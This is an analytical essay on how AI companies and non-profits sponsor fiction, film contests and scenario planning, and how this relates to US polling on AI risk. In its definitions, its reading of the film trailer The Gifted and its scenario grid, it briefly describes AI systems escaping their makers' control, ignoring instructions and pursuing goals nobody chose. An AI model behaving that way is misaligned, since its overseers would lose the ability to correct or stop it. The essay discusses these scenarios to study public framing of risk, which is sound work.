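# Industry-sponsored narratives and public perception of advanced AI risk

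## What is an industry-sponsored narrative, and what does the public believe about AI risk?

An industry-sponsored narrative is a public account of a product, technology or danger, paid for, commissioned or rewarded by a company or industry with a stake in what people believe. For example, in the decades after the Second World War, recycling businesses opposed the common term "resource recovery", which covered both recycling and burning rubbish. They promoted "resource recovery and recycling" instead, which made the advantages of recycling easier to see, and their industry grew fast.

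*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) retells that case from the management literature, where a "strategic frame" is a way of presenting something that a firm or industry deliberately adopts to advance its interests. The recyclers' phrase was also more accurate than the one it replaced, so sponsorship alone doesn't prove that a narrative is deceptive. Companies that build AI and their financial backers now pay for films, short stories, scenario exercises, advertisements and influencers' posts that may affect how dangerous people think the technology is.

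Advanced AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable AI. It includes misuse, such as using a model to attack a power grid, and loss of human control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them. The public also worries about lost jobs, higher electricity bills and the effects of chatbots on children. These concerns fall outside advanced AI risk, though pollsters often group them all together.

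A narrative links causes, actors and outcomes in a story about what AI is and where it leads. In one familiar example, American firms are racing Chinese ones, and safety rules would make them lose. A frame is a smaller unit, a choice of what to stress and what to leave out that influences how people judge a question. For example, calling an AI system a tool shifts responsibility for harm towards its user, while calling it an agent draws attention to what it might do by itself. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and ran text analysis on about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. They found three main disputes over frames: how developers make AI, how much of a mind it has, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. AI companies have a large financial stake in the third dispute.

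Scholars who study these stories think they have important effects. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that narratives set the limits of the discussion, including which questions people think to ask, and so influence how AI is designed, used and regulated. Sarah Dillon, Beth Singler and Kanta Dihal suggest something similar in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an account of a research programme on AI in fiction, pointing to earlier stories about nuclear energy, genetic engineering and stem cells. These arguments are based on texts and history, and experiments are needed to test whether a particular film or advertisement changes anyone's beliefs.

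Sponsorship can be open or hard to trace. Sponsored fiction consists of stories or films that an interested party has paid for, commissioned or rewarded. A foresight programme uses scenarios, policy blueprints or workshops to describe possible futures and prepare for them. Reassurance messaging aims to lower concern about a risk or raise confidence that somebody is handling it. In a third-party campaign, the interested party pays but a separate group, publisher or influencer delivers the message. In American politics, the messenger may be a super PAC or a dark-money group. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. A dark-money group is a non-profit that spends on politics without having to name its donors. Manufactured doubt, the harshest of these terms, is a deliberate effort to make well-supported evidence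 of harm look uncertain.

### Narrative capture

Critics of corporate storytelling sometimes use the term "narrative capture", which has no settled meaning. One workable definition is that an interested party has so much control over how public accounts of a risk are made or selected that nobody produces contrary accounts, hardly anyone hears them, or audiences dismiss them without weighing their merits. A company can advertise heavily without meeting this definition.

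Persuasion is the ordinary attempt to change someone's mind, and it leaves opponents free to answer. Propaganda is a sponsor's systematic, one-sided persuasion for a cause, usually at mass scale. Both words describe messages or campaigns, while capture describes the state of a whole public discussion. Capture could occur without any misleading messages. For example, if one company funded most of the films, fellowships and conferences on a subject, people who hoped for its money might never propose projects that would be awkward for the company.

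Regulatory capture is an older idea about what happens inside government. It means that regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. An industry could capture its regulator even while the public thought very badly of the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly to their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this argument to AI. The gains from a badly drawn rule go to a few large companies while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the companies have far more reason to try to shape the rule. Capture is one of the article's main arguments against writing new laws for new technologies.

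Information capture, a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, is narrower. Companies gain control of an agency's rule-making by flooding the agency with so much technical material that other parties lack the resources to keep up. Information capture works through an excess of information, whereas narrative capture leaves the public with too few accounts. To show that capture has happened, an investigator needs evidence of control, such as who chose the projects and who could veto a script, which is rarely visible in a finished film or report.

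### Who the industry is and what it stands to lose

"The industry" is shorthand for at least four groups that make money in different ways. Model developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train large AI systems and sell access to them or build them into other products. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that run those systems. Investors range from venture funds with stakes in dozens of start-ups to large technology companies that own stakes in their competitors. Trade groups lobby and advertise for their dues-paying members. Some firms belong to several groups. Google, for example, develops models, designs chips and has invested in Anthropic. One can infer from each business how it might gain or lose from public worry about AI, but these incentives don't prove its motives.

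Developers have a lot at stake in whether the public fears AI, because frightened people may avoid it. In a survey of 2,000 people in the UK by King's College London (2026), 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies and 41% were afraid of AI. Yet 43% of the same sample expected to use AI in future, against 26% who did not. Fear may therefore affect developers' sales less than it affects the laws they face.

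Developers have differing interests in regulation. Audits and licences are expensive, and a company with billions in revenue can afford them more easily than a start-up can. If new rules entrench the incumbents, as Dickinson expects, a leading developer may gain from the public concern that leads to them. A developer known for caution also gains an advantage over rivals known for haste. Companies that trail the leaders have more to lose from regulation, and so do those that let anyone download and adapt their models, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

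In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. They also reported that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage. Company leaders might call for a slowdown because they are sincerely alarmed, or because their companies are ahead and would benefit from rules that competitors cannot meet. An outsider cannot tell which from the call alone.

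A chip maker has less reason to be ambivalent. It earns more when its customers do more computing, so a slowdown means smaller orders, and licensing models does not protect it from its own competitors. Fear of China is a special case because it strengthens the arguments both for building fast at home and for banning exports of advanced chips.

Investors' interests depend on what they own. A fund with money in many young companies wants low entry costs and light regulation, while a large shareholder in one leading developer might welcome barriers to entry. Both lose if concern about AI grows strong enough to halt new models altogether. Trade groups need positions that members with conflicting interests can share, so they tend to favour broad themes such as innovation and national competition. They also benefit from threatening legislation, which gives members a reason to keep paying dues.

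Opposition to data centres is one of the few public concerns that hurt all four groups, and Ortutay and Sanders noted that it was prominent in major midterm races. On most other questions, a reader cannot infer from the label "industry-sponsored" which side a message favours.

### Opinion in late 2026

Most Americans are wary of AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults called it extremely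 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked that month, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse and loss of control are both advanced AI risks, but a message that eases concern about one may not ease concern about the other.

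Wording can change such numbers considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys. Roser included only polls with randomly recruited respondents, because panels that anyone can join can give very inaccurate results. In one such opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

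| Pollster | Fieldwork in 2026 | US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer, with a middle answer on offer |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% equally both |
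| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative answers than positive |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

Pew's question has the longest record. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 (when the wording differed slightly) and 38% in December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2026). It had reached 52% by the summer of 2023, and the yearly readings since then are 51%, 50% and 52%. Nearly all of the change came within about eight months, and the figure has hardly changed in the three years since, though models became much more capable.

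In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Results like these suggest that reassuring company accounts have not won over the American public. They don't show whether alarming accounts have done so, or what legislators hear.

In a Gallup study covered by Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, more adults voiced positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern that Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Americans mostly see AI's present effect on society as mixed, but those who call it negative outnumber those who call it positive by 35% to 10% in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global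 attitudes toward AI*. Comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of use, since rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. Still, the pattern offers little support to a company that expects people to trust AI more as they become familiar with it.

### Concern, likelihood and support for rules

Roser reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival, then writes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. The slip is mild, since a concerned person presumably sees some risk, but it hides how small they may think that risk is. Concern depends on how bad something would be as well as how likely it seems, which is why people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. The phrase "could potentially" also makes it easy for anyone who puts the chance above zero to say yes.

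The numbers are lower when pollsters ask about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a poll that asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% in each country picked AI, compared with 53–65% for nuclear war. Because respondents could pick only three causes, a person could think AI quite dangerous and still leave it out.

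Only 6% of voters in Jain's sample named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI. These voters may still care about the risk but rank issues such as prices and health care higher, or they may doubt that any candidate would do much about AI.

Support for regulating AI is common even among people who are hopeful about it. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that, in the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very good effect on the country still faulted the government for regulating it too little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 25% were unconcerned about human survival. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one American in ten held both views.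 Support for a halt was lower, with 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents choosing to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% choosing to slow down.

The measures can also change differently over time. Pew's overall figure stayed flat after mid-2023, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and barely changed among conservatives (45%, then 44%). YouGov recruits volunteers to its panel, so its results are firmer evidence of the change over time than of the level of concern. An April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked separately about worry, the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and regulation.

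A sponsor may design a message to change only one of these measures. An advertisement about a company's safety testing could lower concern without changing anyone's view of what an unsafe system would do. A campaign about the race with China could turn people against domestic AI rules while acknowledging that AI is dangerous. A researcher who tracked only concern would record no effect from that campaign.

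## How have technology companies used fiction and film?

Companies paid for depictions of the future long before AI became a public worry. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors' Futurama exhibit carried visitors over a huge model of a motorised America. Since about 2011, computer and software companies have also paid for short stories and films. A story can make a future feel familiar without making claims that critics could check or refute.

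### Stories from the laboratory

Intel's Tomorrow Project began as an aid to engineers. Chips take years to design, so Intel employed a futurist, Brian David Johnson, to work out what people might want from computers a decade ahead. Johnson set out his method, "science fiction prototyping", in a 2011 book. The story serves as a prototype, a rough early version that reveals faults cheaply. A writer starts from a real piece of research, builds a world around it and finds the point where the technology changes that world. The story then follows the effects on people and shows how they adapt. Afterwards, the engineers ask what they have learned.

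For its first English-language anthology, Intel introduced four writers, including Douglas Rushkoff and Scarlett Thomas, to its research in fields such as robotics and photonics (the use of light to carry data). Intel gave the book away under its own name, so readers knew who had paid for it. Science fiction prototyping needs stories in which things go wrong, because engineers learn little from fiction in which everything works. But the stories start from a technology that somebody is already developing, so their writers are unlikely to question whether anyone should develop it.

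In November 2015 Microsoft released *Future Visions*, a free e-book of eight stories and a short graphic novel. It invited established writers such as Ann Leckie, David Brin and Greg Bear to meet its researchers, who were working on subjects such as machine translation and quantum computing. Microsoft presented the book as a look at where its research might lead, and the subtitle, "Original Science Fiction Inspired by Microsoft", disclosed the sponsor. The writers were free to show technology failing. The plot of Leckie's "Another Word for World" depends on a translating machine's errors, but somebody can fix a faulty translator, unlike an AI system that its makers cannot stop.

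Neither Intel nor Microsoft publicised what it paid the writers. The writers' contracts are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had the right to ask for changes.

### Google's films

In 2025, Google and Range Media Partners, a Hollywood talent-management and production company, launched AI on Screen, a programme of short films about people's relationships with AI. Google announced the programme publicly and hired professional film-makers, and the two companies hoped to turn some of the shorts into features. In one of the first, *Sweetwater*, Michael Keaton directs and plays a man who visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his late mother, a celebrity.

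The same year, the two companies launched 100 Zeros, a wider initiative to back film and television projects. Google sells AI tools for making films, which gives it a commercial reason to back such projects that is unrelated to advanced AI risk. When Google supported a film competition through 100 Zeros in 2026, it recommended its video tool, Flow, to entrants and said it wanted to lower production barriers for new film-makers.

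### The Future Vision XPRIZE

That competition, the Future Vision XPRIZE, required entries to be optimistic. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded both the competition and XPRIZE, an American non-profit that runs contests with large prizes. The launch announcement, XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, invited people anywhere in the world to submit a three-minute film or trailer and an outline of the full story. Entries had to show "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". In its own call for entries, Google asked for an "optimistic, technology-forward" future.

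Diamandis wanted to counter films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. In an interview for *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he argued that people who see only frightening futures on screen have no reason to look forward to the real one.

The brief did allow stories about danger. Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition*, a third-party listing for would-be entrants, paraphrased the guidelines as permitting villains and real human costs, provided that humanity "ultimately figures it out". If the listing is accurate, entrants could write about a dangerous AI only if people defeat or tame it. That would exclude stories in which people fail to stop the AI, which are the ones that people worried about loss of control most want others to take seriously.

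The winner of the Future Vision XPRIZE was to receive $2.5 million towards a feature film and $100,000 in cash. Four runners-up would get $100,000 each and ten finalists $10,000 each. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) reports that the $2.5 million is an equity investment, so whoever provides it will own a share in the film.

The organisers publicly named their backers. In August XPRIZE (2026) thanked three sponsors: the software company Salesforce, the asset manager ARK Invest and the video-game services company Xsolla. It also thanked one donor, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Google and Range were partners and would help produce the winning film. Moonshots, the media and events organisation behind the competition, also listed Ben Horowitz among the backers of its awards event. Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital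 firm with large investments in AI. The announcements gave the size of the prizes but not how much each backer had contributed.

Some of the competition's backers also helped choose the winner. In August, XPRIZE announced four judges: Mira Lane, Google's vice president for technology and society; the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson; the novelist Neal Stephenson; and Rod Roddenberry, who had given money to the competition and whose father created *Star Trek*. Mega reported that by the final on 25 September, John Zissimos, Salesforce's chief brand and creative officer, was also a judge. Three of the five judges in Mega's account therefore had a tie to one of the competition's backers or partners.

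The earlier rounds were harder for outsiders to follow. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, XPRIZE said that a partner was managing the review and that XPRIZE itself had not been directly involved in judging so far, but it promised to play an active role in the final phases. It also took down videos it considered "inconsistent with XPRIZE's values", explaining that some content might be difficult to watch. Nothing suggests that XPRIZE removed videos for being pessimistic about AI.

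The winner, out of more than 2,500 entries, was *The Gifted*, a trailer that a film-maker called Jeff Synthesized developed alone and made with AI. It also won the public vote, which was worth another $50,000. This suggests that the judges' choice appealed to people other than the sponsor, though voters could choose only among entries written to the same brief.

### What happens to loss of control in the stories

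*Sweetwater* and *The Gifted* both involve a son, a dead mother and a machine that partly brings her back. *Sweetwater* is intimate and rather sad, and its questions about grief and about who may copy a dead person could easily disturb a viewer. It doesn't raise the issue of losing control of AI, since a hologram in a family house threatens nobody outside it.

In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his mother from her texts, voice and diary. According to Mega, the resulting AI "begins affecting the world in unexpected ways". Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary based on Google's announcement, adds that what emerges across the town's networks "quietly cares for his entire community".

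Without the word "cares", this is close to a standard account of losing control of an AI system. A child has built something he does not fully understand, it has spread through a town's computers, and it acts on people who seem not to have asked for its help. The story is reassuring because the AI turns out to be kind. Its kindness appears to come from the love that went into making it, so nobody in the story has to solve the safety researchers' problem of making sure a powerful system's goals are good before it's too late to change them. A viewer might come away less worried about an AI spreading beyond its maker's control, even though the film contains no argument that this would be safe.

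This reading is provisional because the feature does not exist yet and the full script may be darker than the trailer. Google describes the film as inspired by a deeply personal story, and there is no sign that a sponsor asked for a gentle AI. A film about grief also does not need to teach AI safety. The competition matters more than any one entry because its brief would have favoured a kind AI whichever entry had won.

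### How a sponsor can steer without editing a line

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a pair of essays that set out visions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. According to the paper, an established vision of AGI leaves out futures with a slower pace or different institutions in charge without any argument against them. They "simply do not appear". In the same way, a contest whose brief asks for hopeful films about technology rarely has to reject a film in which people flourish because they decided not to build something, since few entrants would think of sending one.

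The same work objects that such visions show the poor and the sick benefiting but are never written by them. The XPRIZE did better on this point than most corporate storytelling, because anyone with an internet connection could enter.

A company can influence what writers know without hiding anything, just by giving them time with its own experts. Microsoft's authors met Microsoft's researchers, who could explain in detail what their work might achieve. A writer who had spent the same day with a critic of the company, or with workers whom the technology might replace, would probably have written different plots.

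Selection has more influence as the number of entries grows. More than 2,500 submissions competed for five places in the live final, so the people who made the first cut decided most of what the judges saw. A sponsor who sits only on the final panel has little control over that cut, but one who helps choose the reviewers or writes their scoring guide could have a great deal.

The need for funding can affect a story even after the prize is awarded. The $2.5 million will pay for only a modest feature, and the investment company Republic Film plans to invite the public to invest as well. Google will supply creative technology and production support. A film-maker with this backing has good reason to keep the partners happy, even if none of them comments on the script.

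A company that distributes films can drop one late in production, but another distributor may pick it up, as happened with *Artificial*. Luca Guadagnino's $40 million drama follows OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, up to and through his dismissal and return in 2023. Amazon MGM Studios dropped the film in June 2026, when it was nearly complete, and Neon took it on. Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI months before dropping the film, as Coyle (2026) noted in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*. The studio said another distributor would serve the film better but did not explain why. Cheng and Loving (2026) wrote in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* that Hollywood was bound to be suspicious, but the timing does not establish Amazon's motive.

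Neon, an independent distributor, bought the dropped film after a bidding process and showed it at the New York Film Festival in October. It is due in cinemas on Christmas Day, according to *The Reviews Are In* (Dellinger, 2026). *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026), written after the screening, calls it a "chilling warning about AI". If rival distributors are willing to bid, dropping a finished film may only give it more publicity. A story eliminated at the brief or the first cut can't be rescued this way, because there is no finished film to buy.

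### Is culture skewed towards dystopia?

The sponsors' main defence is that they are correcting an imbalance. According to Moonshots, most of the futures people see "are the ones falling apart". Some scholars also want more hopeful visions. Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, argues for a humble, pragmatic utopianism in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), an essay on the website of Google DeepMind's institute. The essay's page carries the line "Averting apocalypse is not enough: we need visions of utopia too."

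The best evidence in the sponsors' favor comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None was studying a STEM subject, and 45 did not like science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

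The students described bad futures vividly, often drawing on films, but good futures only briefly and vaguely. About a third used a title such as *The Matrix* as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would understand. One student imagining a good future said that healthcare and education "would be much better" and that every country would be more secure. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of positive stories to draw on, not a lack of will.

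This study partly supports Diamandis's argument. Science fiction reached even students who disliked it, and it gave them far more material for imagining bad futures than good ones. But the students did not usually treat the films as forecasts; they thought, reasonably, that milder versions of the same problems might occur. The interviews also cannot show that films caused the gap. People might find bad futures easier to describe on any subject, because disaster makes for an easier story than contentment.

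Vicsek and Pinter recommend methods such as backcasting, in which people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They hope this would produce politically varied visions that do not leave everything to technical experts. A corporate film prize that requires technology to be part of the answer is a different remedy, and it meets only some of that need.

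There is less evidence about the films themselves. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) reviewed nine feature films about AI, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, and linked the live-action dystopias among them to pessimism about technology. Nine films can illustrate a pattern but cannot show what share of all AI films are bleak. Diamandis challenged his interviewer to name one positive movie about technology, yet his model for the prize was *Star Trek*, one of science fiction's most successful franchises.

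The claim that news coverage is especially hostile to AI looks weak. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 English-language articles, 8,924 about AI and 4,000 for comparison, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified each article's moral, the lesson a reader might take from it, and rated its tone as negative, neutral or positive.

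North American articles about AI were more cautious than those from elsewhere, though North American news was gloomier on every topic. The morals of the AI articles featured words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation" more often, and "progress" and "cooperation" less often.

| Estimated share of articles with a negative tone | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
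| Not about AI | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

By this measure, North American journalists treated AI less harshly than other subjects. Piper and Pearman also compared how often articles carried a cautionary moral. Such morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions, but the difference fell to 5.0 points after they adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the difference, because an article about harm from AI is negative partly because it is cautionary. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that journalists did not treat AI unusually harshly.

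The other regions are not a neutral standard either, because positive coverage of technology means less in countries where the state owns or restricts the press. The data also end in September 2024, so they miss the past two years of rapid progress in AI.

"Skewed" implies there is a correct amount of gloom, which none of these studies can determine. A culture full of warnings may be about right if advanced AI is as dangerous as some of its own developers believe, but it misleads people if the danger is small. A sponsor who calls for balance is therefore making a claim about the size of the risk, even if only implicitly.

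More optimistic films might not win people over, because the public may dislike the hopeful futures on offer as well as having too few of them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that respondents in a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans did not see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive.

### Fiction from non-profits

Non-profits make the same complaint about dystopia and use many of the same methods. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, ran a contest in worldbuilding, the craft of inventing a detailed and consistent fictional world. Entrants had to describe a plausible and aspirational 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. This requirement ruled out a future in which humanity had decided not to build AGI.

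The institute also helped to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television writers, which rewards scripts that show fair and equitable uses of AI, according to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Beatrice Erkers runs the Existential Hope programme at another non-profit, the Foresight Institute, and describes its work as "circulating more constructive visions of the future" in her introduction to Liu, Palmer and Erkers (2026), *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*. An organisation that campaigns about advanced AI risk may also write an optimistic brief, so such a brief is poor evidence that a company is trying to play down the risk.

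The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that sells no AI products, but it has a stake in how people see AI because it wants support for its policies. Its contests therefore count as sponsored fiction, just as Google's films do. One difference is that entries to the Blue Sky contest must depict a fair future, which directs writers towards questions about who benefits and who decides. XPRIZE entries must include hope and technology, and a writer can supply both without mentioning government, laws or voting.

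For AI Policy Futures, which the Hewlett Foundation backed, researchers at Arizona State University and the think tank New America studied how existing science fiction treats AI and looked for stories that could help people think about how to govern it. For them, as for Intel's engineers, a bleak story could be as useful as a hopeful one.

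## Who decides which futures are discussed in company foresight and consultation programmes?

AI companies also publish scenarios, propose policies for the world they expect and consult members of the public about how AI should behave. In most of these programmes the company chooses the question, and a discussion can cover many futures in good faith and still leave out the dangerous ones.

### How planners build scenarios

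A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future might go. Planners write several and prepare for all of them, because they don't expect to predict which one will happen. Herman Kahn developed the practice for American military planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell turned it into a business method. In 1972 Pierre Wack and his colleagues in Shell's London planning group showed managers scenarios in which oil-producing countries forced up the price. When the price roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, Shell's managers had at least considered the possibility.

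Wack later wrote that his team's earliest scenarios had failed because they only combined obvious uncertainties, which gave managers nothing to act on. He learned to separate "predetermined elements", which were already bound to happen, from developments that could go either way. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, later helped to spread a simpler version through consulting. It has four steps:

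1. Choose a question and a date, such as what AI will mean for a country by 2035.
2. List the forces at work, set aside those that look predetermined and pick the two uncertainties that matter most.
3. Give each uncertainty two possible outcomes, cross them in a grid and write a story for each of the four combinations.
4. Draw the implications by testing a plan against every story and keeping the parts that work in all four.

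A sponsor can influence each step, but has the most scope to do so in the second. Whatever the planners call predetermined will appear in every scenario. If they treat rapid AI progress as settled, for example, no scenario will include a pause.

One person can have a large say in which futures a company discusses. Tekogul and Teixeira's *Anticipation for Grand Challenges* describes an American research centre owned by a large multinational company, where Tekogul observed the design team for about two years. Staff collected "future signals", such as news stories that hinted at larger changes. The principal social scientist then looked for patterns, sorted the signals into clusters and wrote short stories about the futures they suggested. The result was usually a deck of 25–28 illustrated cards. Like Intel's futurist, the team wanted to help its own company think ahead, but it also used the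 cards in discussions with customers.

Companies have different incentives for private and published scenarios. A company wants its private scenarios to be accurate, since it loses money when its managers are unprepared. Published scenarios can influence customers, investors and governments, and the company may profit from what they believe. Shell now publishes scenarios too, and its Sky scenario of 2018 described a world that meets the Paris climate goals while using oil and gas for decades.

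Private foresight can also be more unsettling than public foresight. Tekogul and Teixeira describe *The Selfish Ledger*, a video that Nick Foster and David Murphy made for internal use at Google. It depicted a hypothetical store of personal data that nudges people towards chosen outcomes, and it drew criticism when it leaked.

### What happens when one question changes

Suppose planners want to know what AI will mean for a country by 2035. They pick "How fast does AI improve?" and "Can people control it?" as their two uncertainties. A colleague suggests replacing the question about control with "Who adopts it first?" The table shows both sets of four scenarios.

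| | AI improves slowly | AI improves fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Can it be controlled?** Yes | Useful tools spread at a pace that schools and workers can match | Science and incomes leap ahead, and people argue over who gets the gains |
| **Can it be controlled?** No | AI agents ignore instructions and cause costly accidents | Systems pursue goals that nobody chose, and nobody can stop them |
| **Who adopts it first?** Large companies | Big firms pull slightly ahead of their rivals | Profits soar and many office workers lose their jobs |
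| **Who adopts it first?** Small firms and public services | Clinics and local businesses work a little better | Public services improve quickly and small firms challenge large ones |

In all four adoption scenarios, AI does what its operators want. The grid therefore excludes loss of control, although nobody has argued that it is unlikely. The scenarios could still include misuse, since criminals can also be early adopters, but the planners would have to think of adding it.

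The omission does the most damage at the fourth step. A government might find that retraining grants and competition law help in every adoption scenario, and conclude that its plan is robust without having tested it against a system that nobody can switch off. If the grid had included the control question, officials would have had a reason to consider safety tests before release or limits on what companies may build.

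Adoption is still a sensible subject. A labour ministry may need the grid about adoption, and the grid about control shows little about who gains or loses. A grid with two uncertainties can't cover everything, so readers need to know what the planners left out and where to find it.

### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program in mid-2025, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* reported that the prediction had upset the Trump administration. The programme began with grants of $10,000–50,000 for studies that researchers could finish in six months, along with policy symposia in Washington and London.

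Anthropic published a list of research questions but invited applicants to propose others. Several questions concerned support for displaced workers. Another was "What regulatory reforms would unleash AI's potential for economic growth?", which assumes that existing rules are holding growth back. Anthropic also asked how to accelerate beneficial adoption.

The programme is now far larger, and its agenda has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out policies for unemployment at about 5%, at about 10% and at an unprecedented level. For the 10% case, it suggested paying firms to manage job losses gradually, so slower adoption had become part of the discussion. Anthropic dealt with dangerous capabilities in a separate framework, which would let governments block some deployments.

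Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research at the same time, and in July it published the terms in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most projects will receive $5–30 million, and none will receive less than $1 million. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, but individuals cannot. Anthropic explained that it had struggled to manage many small grants. These terms exclude the small organisations and lone critics who might ask the least expected questions. However, the fund's five priorities include research on taxes on automation and computing power, which could cost Anthropic money.

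The programme's most elaborate piece of foresight appeared in September, an interactive tool called Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. It presents three scenarios for the American economy in 2030:

| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of national income | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 59.4% | Has roughly the effect the internet had |
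| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 56.1% | Can do half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 45.2% | Does nearly all knowledge work without supervision |

The tool includes serious harms from AI. In its extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay falls by more than 10% and unemployment rises beyond the level of a typical recession. That scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, one of the developments most feared by researchers worried about loss of control. But in the tool, these systems take people's jobs and otherwise behave as intended.

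Users can change five assumptions: what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how productive it makes people and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. None of these covers whether anyone can control AI. Anthropic acknowledges leaving out "possible catastrophic risks", policy responses and financial disruption, but does so in a note at the end, after the reader has seen an economy growing by 15% a year.

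The omission also affected an August survey in which Anthropic put the tool's five questions to 10,980 Americans. Anthropic found that the typical respondent's answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. The questions gave respondents no way to say that they expected AI to escape human control, although most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll a month later had some concern about human survival.

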